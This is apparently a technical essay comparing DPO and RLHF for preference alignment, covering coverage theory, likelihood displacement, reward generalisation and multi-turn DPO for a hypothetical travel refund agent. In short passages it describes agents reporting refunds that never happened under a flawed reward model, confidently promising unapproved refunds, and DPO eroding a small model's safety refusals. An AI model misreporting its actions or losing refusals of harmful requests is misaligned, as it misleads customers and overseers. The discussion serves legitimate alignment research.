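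The two guarantees bound the shortfall from the best achievable objective J:

DPO: J(π*) − J(π_dpo) = O( C_glo · √ε_dpo )

RLHF: J(π*) − J(π_rlhf) = O( C_ε · √ε_reward ), with ε = 2R′ / β

Here ε_dpo and ε_reward are the mean squared errors of the implicit and explicit rewards on the reference model's responses. If these errors are equal, RLHF's bound is never worse than DPO's. But the theorem doesn't show that they are equal, and an upper bound on a shortfall doesn't determine its actual size.

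RLHF's advantage here depends on the assumption that the reward is bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without it RLHF fails on the same counterexample, since a reward model that gives the third response an unlimited score would shift all the probability to that response. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio to the reference model, so it has no such limit when the reference probability is close to zero.

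They also prove that DPO gets the same kind of guarantee as RLHF if it is restricted to policies within the KL limit. Their method, HyPO, approximates this restriction by adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO. RLHF's advantage in the theorem therefore comes from controlling how far the policy's own outputs move, and a separate reward model isn't essential to it.

A policy can stay within a finite KL limit and still produce bad responses often. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly scores it +1 and everything else −1. With β at 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum writes that response about 33% of the time, while its KL divergence stays well within the limit of 20. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a modest KL divergence allows exponentially large probability ratios, so they have to assume that C_ε is reasonably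 small.

Later summaries sometimes overstate the result. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that online methods need coverage only of the single best policy, but Song and colleagues conjecture the opposite for standard RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi also credit the advantage to exploration, but the original proof relies on the KL limit, and its reward model learns from the same fixed pairs with no new labels.

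Even global coverage may not be enough for DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses, unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, but a policy too limited to represent the true reward. If comparisons between the first two responses greatly outnumber the rest, DPO learns the right behaviour. With other proportions, it can learn the reverse, or nothing. A few refund calls in the travel company's pairs may therefore not be enough, because the share of each comparison can affect what DPO learns. This case doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' positive result for DPO, which assumes an accurate implicit reward.

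### Zeros, training paths and new prompts

Language models almost never assign a response a probability of exactly zero. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when the reference model and the sampling process both give every response some probability, DPO has a single optimal policy. With unlimited data, the policy that puts 0.9 probability on an unseen response is therefore not optimal.

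Real datasets are finite, though. A response with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 2% chance of appearing among the 20,000 responses in 10,000 pairs. If it doesn't appear, the loss has no term for it, just as if its probability were zero.

A more serious objection is that training may never reach the bad minimiser. With β at 0.1, reducing the loss in the three-response example from 0.693 to 0.095 requires making the second response ten billion times less likely than the first, and most training runs stop long before that. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also criticises the theorem for considering only where optimisation ends, when the path matters too.

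Ma and colleagues derive an update formula that shows the path in a simple case, where the model has an independent, adjustable score for each response. For one pair and a small step of size δ, the relative changes in probability are

chosen: δ · (1 − π⁺ + π⁻)

rejected: −δ · (1 + π⁺ − π⁻)

every other response: δ · (π⁻ − π⁺)

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. In the three-response example these start equal, so the third response doesn't change at first, and it loses probability as soon as the first pulls ahead. Gradient training from the reference model would therefore approach the good policy, despite the bad one having the same loss.

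But unseen responses gain probability whenever the rejected response is more likely than the chosen one. If the rejected response has probability 0.3, the chosen one has 0.1, and δ is 0.1, every unseen response becomes 2% more likely, whatever its quality. Whole responses usually have tiny probabilities, so the formula is more useful for a single choice, such as whether the next token starts a tool call. Neural networks also share parameters between responses, and in the eight-prompt experiment an unseen response gained a lot of probability.

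The coverage theorem assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution. It therefore applies to the travel company's refund requests, which appear in the preference data with only text replies, but it gives no guarantee for a visa-application task that no prompt in the data resembles.

### Why the chosen response can lose probability

The fall Lambert reported in the chosen response's probability is common. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it when Pythia-410M, a small open model, is trained on HH-RLHF.

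The DPO gradient explains how this can happen. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A training step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, so to a first approximation the log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻

rejected: g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²

If the two gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. But if g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, their dot product is 1.6. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by −0.6 and the rejected one's by −2.4. Both responses become less likely, but the DPO loss still falls because it depends only on the margin between them, which grows by 1.8.

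Similar responses have similar gradients. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that the chosen response's probability can fall when it resembles the rejected response. Unlikely tokens usually have larger gradients than likely ones, so this effect is probably worse when the rejected response came from another model.

Yan and colleagues instead emphasise that the loss gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is π⁺ / π⁻ times as large as the gradient with respect to the chosen response's probability. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, the ratio is 100. They conclude that DPO gradually becomes a method for suppressing rejected responses. However, much of this imbalance comes from measuring gradients with respect to probability. The gradients with respect to log-probability are equal and opposite, and Yan and colleagues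 report in their appendix that gradients for individual tokens are similar in size. The words and patterns that the two responses share, which they also discuss, seem a better explanation.

Sometimes the fall in the probability of chosen responses is almost mathematically unavoidable. The average of log(π / π_ref) over responses sampled from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an analysis that uses this identity to conclude that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen responses. Song and colleagues object that the argument holds only if the chosen responses have the same distribution as the reference model's samples, whereas in a standard dataset the reference model also generates the rejected responses, so only the average over both has to fall.

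Their objection is weaker when a team first fine-tunes the reference model on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for pairs written by other models. The reference distribution then roughly matches the chosen responses, so their average log-probability can hardly rise. A modest drop after this fine-tuning is not a reason to stop training.

### Where the lost probability goes

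The lost probability can go to better responses than any in the pairs. Suppose the travel company's reference model gives 25% to each of four replies, which are brief or long and either do or don't include a concrete next step. In the pairs, a brief reply beats a long one when neither has a next step, and a long reply with a next step beats a long one without. The pairs never include a brief reply with a next step. If the model treats the two qualities as additive and learns an implicit reward of 0.1 for each, then with β at 0.1 the probabilities become:

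| Reply | In the pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no next step | rejected | 25% | 7% |
| Brief, no next step | chosen | 25% | 20% |
| Long, next step | chosen | 25% | 20% |
| Brief, next step | absent | 25% | 53% |

Both chosen replies lose probability, while the best reply's probability more than doubles. RLHF would reach the same policy using an additive reward model with the same scores. But if the two qualities were sounding certain and promising a refund, the same arithmetic would give a 53% probability to a reply that confidently promises a refund nobody had approved.

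Song and colleagues simulated both outcomes. In the first experiment, each of 100 responses had 16 numerical features, and the preference pairs covered 50 responses but not the best one. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses fell and that of the best response rose. In the second experiment, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs covered half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, and those responses could be arbitrarily bad.

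In a language model, a pair's influence depends on how the network represents the text. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair and found that responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while an unrelated response barely changed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO cannot promote good behaviour without sufficient coverage, however low its loss. That seems too strong given the first simulation.

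The probability may also go to whatever response the model already prefers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* calls this the squeezing effect: DPO moves probability from almost every response to the most likely one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same concentration in Pythia-410M, where already improbable outputs lost disproportionately more probability. If an agent usually answers in text, a rare but correct refund call could easily lose probability in this way.

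Displacement can also undo safety training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* recounts that Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply. The researchers who found this measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses in each pair and removed the pairs with problematic scores. This filtering could work better than adding an imitation loss on the chosen responses.

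High accuracy at ranking pairs will not reveal any of this. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) formally makes the point that correct ranking alone doesn't establish that a policy's outputs have improved. It is therefore worth tracking the chosen responses' log-probabilities during DPO training and, more importantly, reading samples from the policy.

### The 2024 experiments

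Xu and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started with Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that doesn't match the preference data. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, a model released with the SafeRLHF dataset.

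| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning the reference model on matching data raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. It added little to PPO's safety rate, which was already 99.5%, but raised PPO's helpfulness to 4.47. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest policy became the next reference model. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. Fresh responses labelled by a reward model therefore closed the safety gap without PPO, but a large gap in helpfulness remained.

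PPO's results also depended on its training pairs. When Xu and colleagues removed every pair with two unsafe or two safe responses, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04, because the reward model had learned only about safety and the policy often refused to answer. Its safety rate was still 94.9%, so a high safety rate can simply reflect frequent refusals.

A test on HH-RLHF bears more directly on coverage. A separate reward model gave the SFT model a score of 0.532. With the full dataset, DPO reached 0.615 and PPO 0.718. With only one helpfulness subset, they reached 0.544 and 0.602. The narrower data hurt both methods, but DPO kept only about 14% of its improvement over the SFT model, while PPO kept about 38%.

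The most dramatic figures come from APPS, a set of programming problems. They give the average share of problems solved with five attempts:

| Reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, pre-trained only | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| CodeLlama-13B after SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

DPO almost completely failed with the unmatched reference model. After SFT brought the model closer to the preference data, DPO's disadvantage shrank from about 13.6 points to 2.3, so most of the disadvantage in this comparison came from the mismatch.

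These coding results don't show that a learned reward model handles missing responses, because PPO's reward came from running tests, with 10 points when a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The same tests were used to label DPO's pairs. When none of the model's own attempts was correct, the chosen response in the pair was a solution from the dataset, which the model might have been very unlikely to write. PPO also ran for 16 epochs and DPO for one, because further DPO training made the model worse.

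On CodeContests, a harder set, Xu and colleagues trained DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT but none after DPO, when it often wrote meaningless code. After PPO, it solved 22.4%, but PPO needed careful tuning. On introductory APPS problems, the basic version of PPO with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0%, well below the SFT model's 38.6%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%.

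### What later studies add

Results from 2025 support the finding that DPO works better on the model's own responses, though less uniformly than the theory might suggest. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, varying the source of the chosen and rejected responses. The responses counted as the model's own came from the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model. The other chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the other rejected responses came from a weaker Qwen model. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated fully correct in both result and working.

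| Chosen / rejected written by | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset / Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results follow the expected order, but the larger model did almost as well when trained on pairs that included none of its own responses. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the 13B model trained only on the larger model's samples, never its own, and changing the source of the responses also changed their quality. The second row of DPO results is still a useful warning, because pairing a reference solution with the model's own wrong answer is common practice and brought almost no improvement here.

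Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on writing Chinese poems and slogans to strict formal rules. PPO followed the required tone pattern more often (0.82 versus 0.75) and did better on every other measure except the number of lines.

Developers can choose how often to refresh DPO's responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that generates responses from a copy of the policy and updates that copy every s training steps. The method is fully online at s = 1 and approaches ordinary offline DPO when s is very large. Iterative DPO uses a few long rounds, so it is close to offline DPO, but it often still outperforms training on a fixed dataset.

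Collecting new preference labels can help more than sampling fresh responses alone. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes an iterative method that actively explores and obtains new labels, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the coverage of the original data. That guarantee applies to simple linear policies, and Shi and colleagues construct a case where online sampling doesn't help. When their policy was too limited to represent the ideal behaviour, DPO and one form of online DPO both ended at the reference model, while RLHF found the best policy available.

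Changing the DPO loss seems a less promising remedy. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 DPO variants under identical conditions, using 100 training runs. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none reliably beat the original. The paper also found that post-training methods ranked differently on models with 3 billion parameters than on models with 7 billion. The 2024 experiments used models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so their rankings may not hold at other sizes.

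## Whether a separate reward model carries over to new tasks

Reward-model RLHF can train on inputs that have no preference pairs, but this helps only if the reward model scores the new responses correctly. The travel company could run its agent on thousands of refund requests, but if the reward model scores a warm apology above a correct refund call, training will push the agent to apologize instead of making the call.

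A DPO-trained policy can also score responses through its implicit reward. If those scores were as accurate on unfamiliar tasks as a separate reward model's, the separate model would add little for scoring responses.

### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues compared the two scorers by training both on one preference dataset at a time, starting from three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). They then measured how often each scorer ranked responses correctly in held-out pairs from the same dataset and in pairs from five other datasets of chat, web-based question answering and summaries.

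On held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was ahead in 52% of runs, about what chance would give. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90% of runs. The lead was small, averaging 3 percentage points with a maximum of 7. The explicit model also did better in separate tests of prompt shift and response shift, which used only Gemma-2B.

A small difference in accuracy can matter more once the scores feed into training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write responses to new prompts, and labeled those responses with either the explicit or the implicit scorer for further rounds of DPO. The first DPO run raised the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two more rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit scorer, reaching 13.86%, and 1.0 point with the implicit one, reaching 11.13%.

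Publicly released models show a similar pattern. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B model ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, and an explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 68.0% correctly. However, the two models' developers used different training data, so the type of scorer may not be the cause of the gap.

### Why implicit rewards depend on wording

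Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each scorer computes its reward. An explicit reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden representation h, the list of numbers that the network computes for the whole prompt and response. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair and leaves the rest of the network fixed. The explicit reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ then changes by

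η · g · h(x′, y′) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability the scorer still gives to the wrong order. The other response gains reward if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Because these representations tend to capture meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward even if it shares no words with it.

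The implicit reward adds up log-probabilities token by token, so its change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token a in the other response and a token b in the chosen one, the coefficient is

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − p(a) − p′(b) + Σᵥ p(v) · p′(v)

Here p is the model's next-token distribution where b occurs, and p′ is its distribution where a occurs. Suppose that in both places the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, "Certainly" 0.4 and everything else very little. The last term is then about 0.41. If the chosen response contains "Sure", the coefficient for another "Sure" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, but for "Certainly" it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49. A step that raises the probability of one word therefore lowers the probability of its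 synonym.

Razin and colleagues prove that in an extreme case, where responses are one token long and the representations stay fixed, the implicit reward ranks unseen responses with exactly 50% accuracy, the same as chance, however long training lasts. Training moves the rewards of any two unseen tokens by the same amount, so those rewards stay equal. An explicit reward model can still rank the responses correctly if their representations separate good ones from bad.

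The result was even starker in a small experiment with longer responses, where training could change the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses agreed and the rejected ones disagreed. Both scorers ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. After the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit scorer's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit scorer's fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing, as expected from the negative coefficients.

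Razin and colleagues then used realistic data to train scorers from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
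| | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward model did better on new wording, but after training on chat it was 10 points behind on maths and code. After training on maths, neither scorer did much better than chance on chat and code. Adding a refund tool to a chat product is probably closer to a change of domain than to new wording, so these results give reason to doubt that an explicit reward model will score refund calls more accurately.

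Lin and colleagues' datasets contained only chat, instructions and summaries. If these differ mainly in style and phrasing, Lin and colleagues' results also fit the wording explanation. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found that the two scorers were almost equally accurate, while Razin and colleagues found an 11-point gap after training on chat. Differences in training settings may explain this disagreement, since Lin and colleagues used separate learning rates and numbers of epochs for the two scorers.

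Explicit scorers also produced wider margins between responses' scores, even after adjusting for scale. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when scores barely differ. But the explicit scorers' margins were also wider on maths and code, where they were less accurate, and a wide margin in favour of the worse response would make training worse.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

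Swamy and colleagues think the separate reward model does better because judging a response is often easier than writing one. If so, reinforcement learning has a smaller problem to solve than DPO, because it searches only among policies that are optimal under a fairly simple reward.

The experiment on Reddit summaries used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so that the algorithm would not affect the comparison. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Online training improved even a policy already trained with DPO on the same human preferences. Nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no further improvement, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from having more samples.

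If the explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, summaries were only two words long, so there was little to write, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge would need to know the reference, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task. On ordinary summaries, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

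Swamy and colleagues use the same idea to explain why explicit reward models rank held-out pairs more accurately than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues dispute that explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ / β). With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, the limit is about 7.4. A model that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to rank every correct answer above every wrong one while still writing a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

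They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit scorer ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, but the model behind the implicit scorer wrote no correct routes.

The two accounts are compatible if one explains how well models score answers and the other explains how well policies write them. Razin and colleagues grant that the difference between scoring and writing may explain why RLHF often produces better policies than DPO. Their experiment produced a model that scored answers well but could not write correct ones, and further online training might help in that situation. However, the policy must sometimes write a correct answer for the reward model to reward. A policy that never calls the refund tool does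 not meet this condition, and neither does the one that never found a route.

### When DPO did better on news

A result in the original DPO paper seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues took policies trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries in the news dataset.

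| Sampling temperature | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

At temperature 0, DPO led PPO by more on news articles than on Reddit posts, where DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. But when Lin and colleagues tested reward models on the same shift from Reddit to news, the explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit one.

Both results can hold because one test measured policies and the other measured scorers. PPO trained on extra unlabelled prompts, but those were also Reddit posts, so the reward model never scored a news summary during training. Both policies had to apply what they had learned on Reddit to news. PPO might have done better if it had trained on news articles, where a more accurate scorer could have helped, but the experiment didn't test this.

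The PPO baseline may also have been weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's success on the paper's familiar tasks to a poor reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three epochs. The reward model can't be the whole explanation, because PPO lost to DPO in a sentiment task even when it had the true reward. PPO probably optimised the reward poorly as well. In Xu and colleagues' coding experiments, better settings more than doubled PPO's score.

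Within a single DPO run, a model can also get better at scoring preference pairs while its outputs get worse. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HH-RLHF. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of its outputs peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward, the reward score and win rate rose together over the range tested, but DPO had the higher win rate when both policies had moved only a little from the reference model.

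Neither DPO nor GRPO was ahead overall in these experiments. On HH-RLHF, DPO won 84.3% of comparisons against the SFT model and GRPO won 81.6%. For models trained on UltraFeedback, DPO won 69.1% and GRPO won 74.2%. He and colleagues got their best results, 87.8% on HH-RLHF and 78.4% on UltraFeedback, by combining ordinary DPO with online training in which the implicit reward scored fresh responses. An implicit reward can therefore score responses usefully when the prompts are familiar and the original pairs remain part of training. He and colleagues warn that its dependence on wording could limit it elsewhere, and that the method can't make up for preference data that represent the task badly.

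### When a model cannot represent the right answer

A reward model can also fail because its design cannot represent the correct reward. The comparison by Shi and colleagues covers four cases, assuming unlimited preference pairs and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal behaviour | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
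| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win |

If neither model can represent the true reward but both can represent the same set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. If the sets differ, the result depends on whether RLHF's explicit reward or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the true one.

The top-right cell shows why a separate reward model isn't always the safer choice. Suppose the travel company saves memory by showing its reward model only the agent's last message. "Your refund is on its way" then gets the same score whether or not the refund call succeeded, and more pairs can't fix that. Reinforcement learning would teach the agent to write the sentence every time. A DPO policy that reads the whole history could learn to write it only after a successful call, if the pairs include both cases.

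Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large on safety preferences, treating an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last layers, and the policy by freezing its first half. RLHF did better with the true reward and a weak policy, while DPO did better with a weak reward model, whether or not the policy was weakened. But they used online DPO, which trains on fresh responses, so the results are weaker evidence about DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

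With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage even if both models can represent the truth. In the earlier example with 1,000 features of which 10 matter, reward learning needed far fewer pairs than DPO. The reason is that DPO has to learn how each token affects everything that follows it. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 0.1 only if the second is right. Under the reference model, the second token is right 90% of the time after first token A and 10% of the time after B. A reward model only has to recognise the right second token. But with β at 0.1, the ideal policy must also raise the odds of A against B by a factor of

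(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 2.2

DPO therefore has to learn a preference between A and B that isn't part of the reward. When many features affect what comes next, the policy that optimizes a reward depends on many of them, even if the reward depends on only a few.

The formal result is narrower than this intuition. Achieving an error of about k log d / n requires searching directly for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical. An efficient method is only guaranteed an error of √(k log d / n). The proof that DPO's error can't fall faster than d / n applies when n is at least about d², and at those sample sizes the efficient method's guarantee is no better than d / n.

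The experiments are more encouraging for RLHF. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. Shi and colleagues also cite Razin and colleagues' accuracy results as support. The results on familiar chat do support them, but on maths and code the implicit reward was more accurate.

### From chat and summaries to tool use

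Most of this evidence comes from single replies in English. Lin and colleagues list code and reasoning among the uses they did not cover. Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage in multi-turn and agentic tasks, because planning makes writing a response harder relative to judging one, but they did not test this.

The wording explanation makes mixed predictions for tools. If a developer renames the refund tool but keeps its purpose, the new calls are close to paraphrases of the old ones, which should favour an explicit reward model. But a refund call with one wrong digit in the booking number is also almost identical to the correct call, and a scorer needs to be sensitive to exact tokens to tell the two apart. Sensitivity to exact tokens might also help explain why the implicit reward did better on maths and code, though Razin and colleagues leave the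 cause open.

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *AgentRM*. They trained scorers on three simulated tasks (online shopping, household chores and science experiments) and tested them on nine, including two tool-use tasks absent from training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model made five attempts at each task and the scorer picked one. The table gives average task scores out of 100.

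| Scorer | Looking up information with tools | Editing to-do lists and spreadsheets | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 76.1 | 41.6 | 52.7 |
| Explicit reward model | 82.1 | 43.9 | 61.5 |
| Implicit reward | 81.2 | 38.8 | 54.7 |
| Language model judge, no extra training | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.1 |

The explicit reward model had a clear lead overall but not on tool-use tasks. For looking up information, all three scorers were within 2 points of one another, and the untrained judge came first. For editing, which changes stored data as a refund does, the explicit model improved on a single attempt by only 2.3 points, and the implicit reward made the results worse. The explicit model's gains on the other tasks did not simply depend on how closely they resembled the training tasks. Its largest gain, from 52.0 to 80.0, was on a text-based maze game absent from training.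 The score rose only from 48.5 to 50.1 on science experiments, which were a training task, and fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning puzzles.

The comparison also favoured the explicit model because Xia and colleagues trained it on estimates of the value of each intermediate step, obtained by searching through many possible continuations, while the implicit reward learned only from final outcomes. Neither reward was trained on preference pairs. Choosing among five attempts is also a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can push the policy toward whatever the scorer overrates.

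Xia and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the policy on one task improved only that task, while fine-tuning a reward model on one task usually helped on others too. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for DPO and similar losses. Under mild assumptions, if training improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. Using a scorer only to choose among finished attempts avoids this problem because the policy doesn't change, but it requires several complete attempts at every task. The travel company can't issue five real refunds and keep the best one, so it would need a simulated booking system.

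## Building preference pairs for multi-turn tool use

Unlike a single chat reply, an agent's actions change the context for its later actions. Two trajectories in a preference pair can therefore differ in both what the model chose to do and what the tools returned, and DPO should train the model only on its own choices.

### How small errors compound

Suppose the travel company's agent has a 2% chance on each turn of leaving the situations its training data covers, for instance by opening the wrong booking, and that it never returns. The chance of completing 30 turns without leaving is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the agent leaves in about 45% of 30-turn episodes. On average, a 30-turn episode contains about 7 turns in unfamiliar situations and a 60-turn episode about 25, so doubling the length more than triples the number of such turns.

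*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) treats this problem, called compounding error, as the main weakness of supervised fine-tuning for agents. Expert trajectories can't cover every history, and the model learns nothing specific about the ones they miss.

Recovering from mistakes makes a large difference. An agent that recovers from four out of five mistakes goes permanently off track in only about 11% of 30-turn episodes. But to learn recovery from preference pairs, the agent needs pairs whose histories already contain a mistake, and expert demonstrations rarely contain any.

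### The DPO loss over several turns

Write sₕ for the history before turn h, aₕ for what the model writes in that turn, and oₕ for the tool result or user message that comes back. An episode τ has H turns and ends with a reward u(τ). The objective from the single-turn case now has a KL penalty for each turn:

average of u(τ) − β · Σₕ KL( π(· | sₕ) ‖ π_ref(· | sₕ) )

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, solve this from the last turn backwards. At the last turn the history is fixed, so the problem is the single-turn one, whose solution has a normalising term Z(s_H). Define V(s) as β · log Z(s). This is the score the agent can expect from history s onwards, after KL penalties. At any earlier turn, an action is worth the average value of the histories it may lead to:

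Q(sₕ, aₕ) = average of V(sₕ₊₁) over the possible oₕ

At the last turn, Q is simply u(τ). The best policy at every turn has the familiar form, with Q in place of the reward, and taking logs gives

β · log( π(aₕ | sₕ) / π_ref(aₕ | sₕ) ) = Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ)

Adding this up over all turns and rearranging gives

u(τ) = β · Σₕ log( π(aₕ | sₕ) / π_ref(aₕ | sₕ) ) + V(s₁) + Σ [ V(sₕ₊₁) − Q(sₕ, aₕ) ], with the last sum over every turn but the final one

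The first term depends on the model's choices. V(s₁) depends only on the starting point, so it cancels when both trajectories in a pair share one. For the travel company, this means the same request and the same snapshot of the booking database. The last sum measures luck, which is how much better or worse each tool result or user reply was than average.

If the tools are deterministic, V(sₕ₊₁) equals Q(sₕ, aₕ) and the luck is zero. Each turn's normalising term cancels against the next turn's until only V(s₁) is left. The loss is then ordinary DPO with the log-ratios summed over the model's turns:

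−log σ( β · Σₕ log-ratio of chosen aₕ − β · Σₕ log-ratio of rejected aₕ )

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reach the same result by treating each token as a turn. The result holds there because adding a token to a text is deterministic. They suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach a web agent how to explore. However, their proof assumes that only the model's own tokens are added to the history, which isn't true once it includes a web page or a customer's reply. The result therefore extends to agents only if the history determines what the tool returns, which is the condition Xiong and colleagues state. A Python interpreter doing mathematics usually meets this condition.

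Shi, Yuan and colleagues seem to disagree. They argue that the normalising term depends on the current history and so can't cancel over several turns. This is correct if the single-turn formula uses each turn's immediate reward. If it uses Q instead, the terms cancel for deterministic tools.

### Masking tool results

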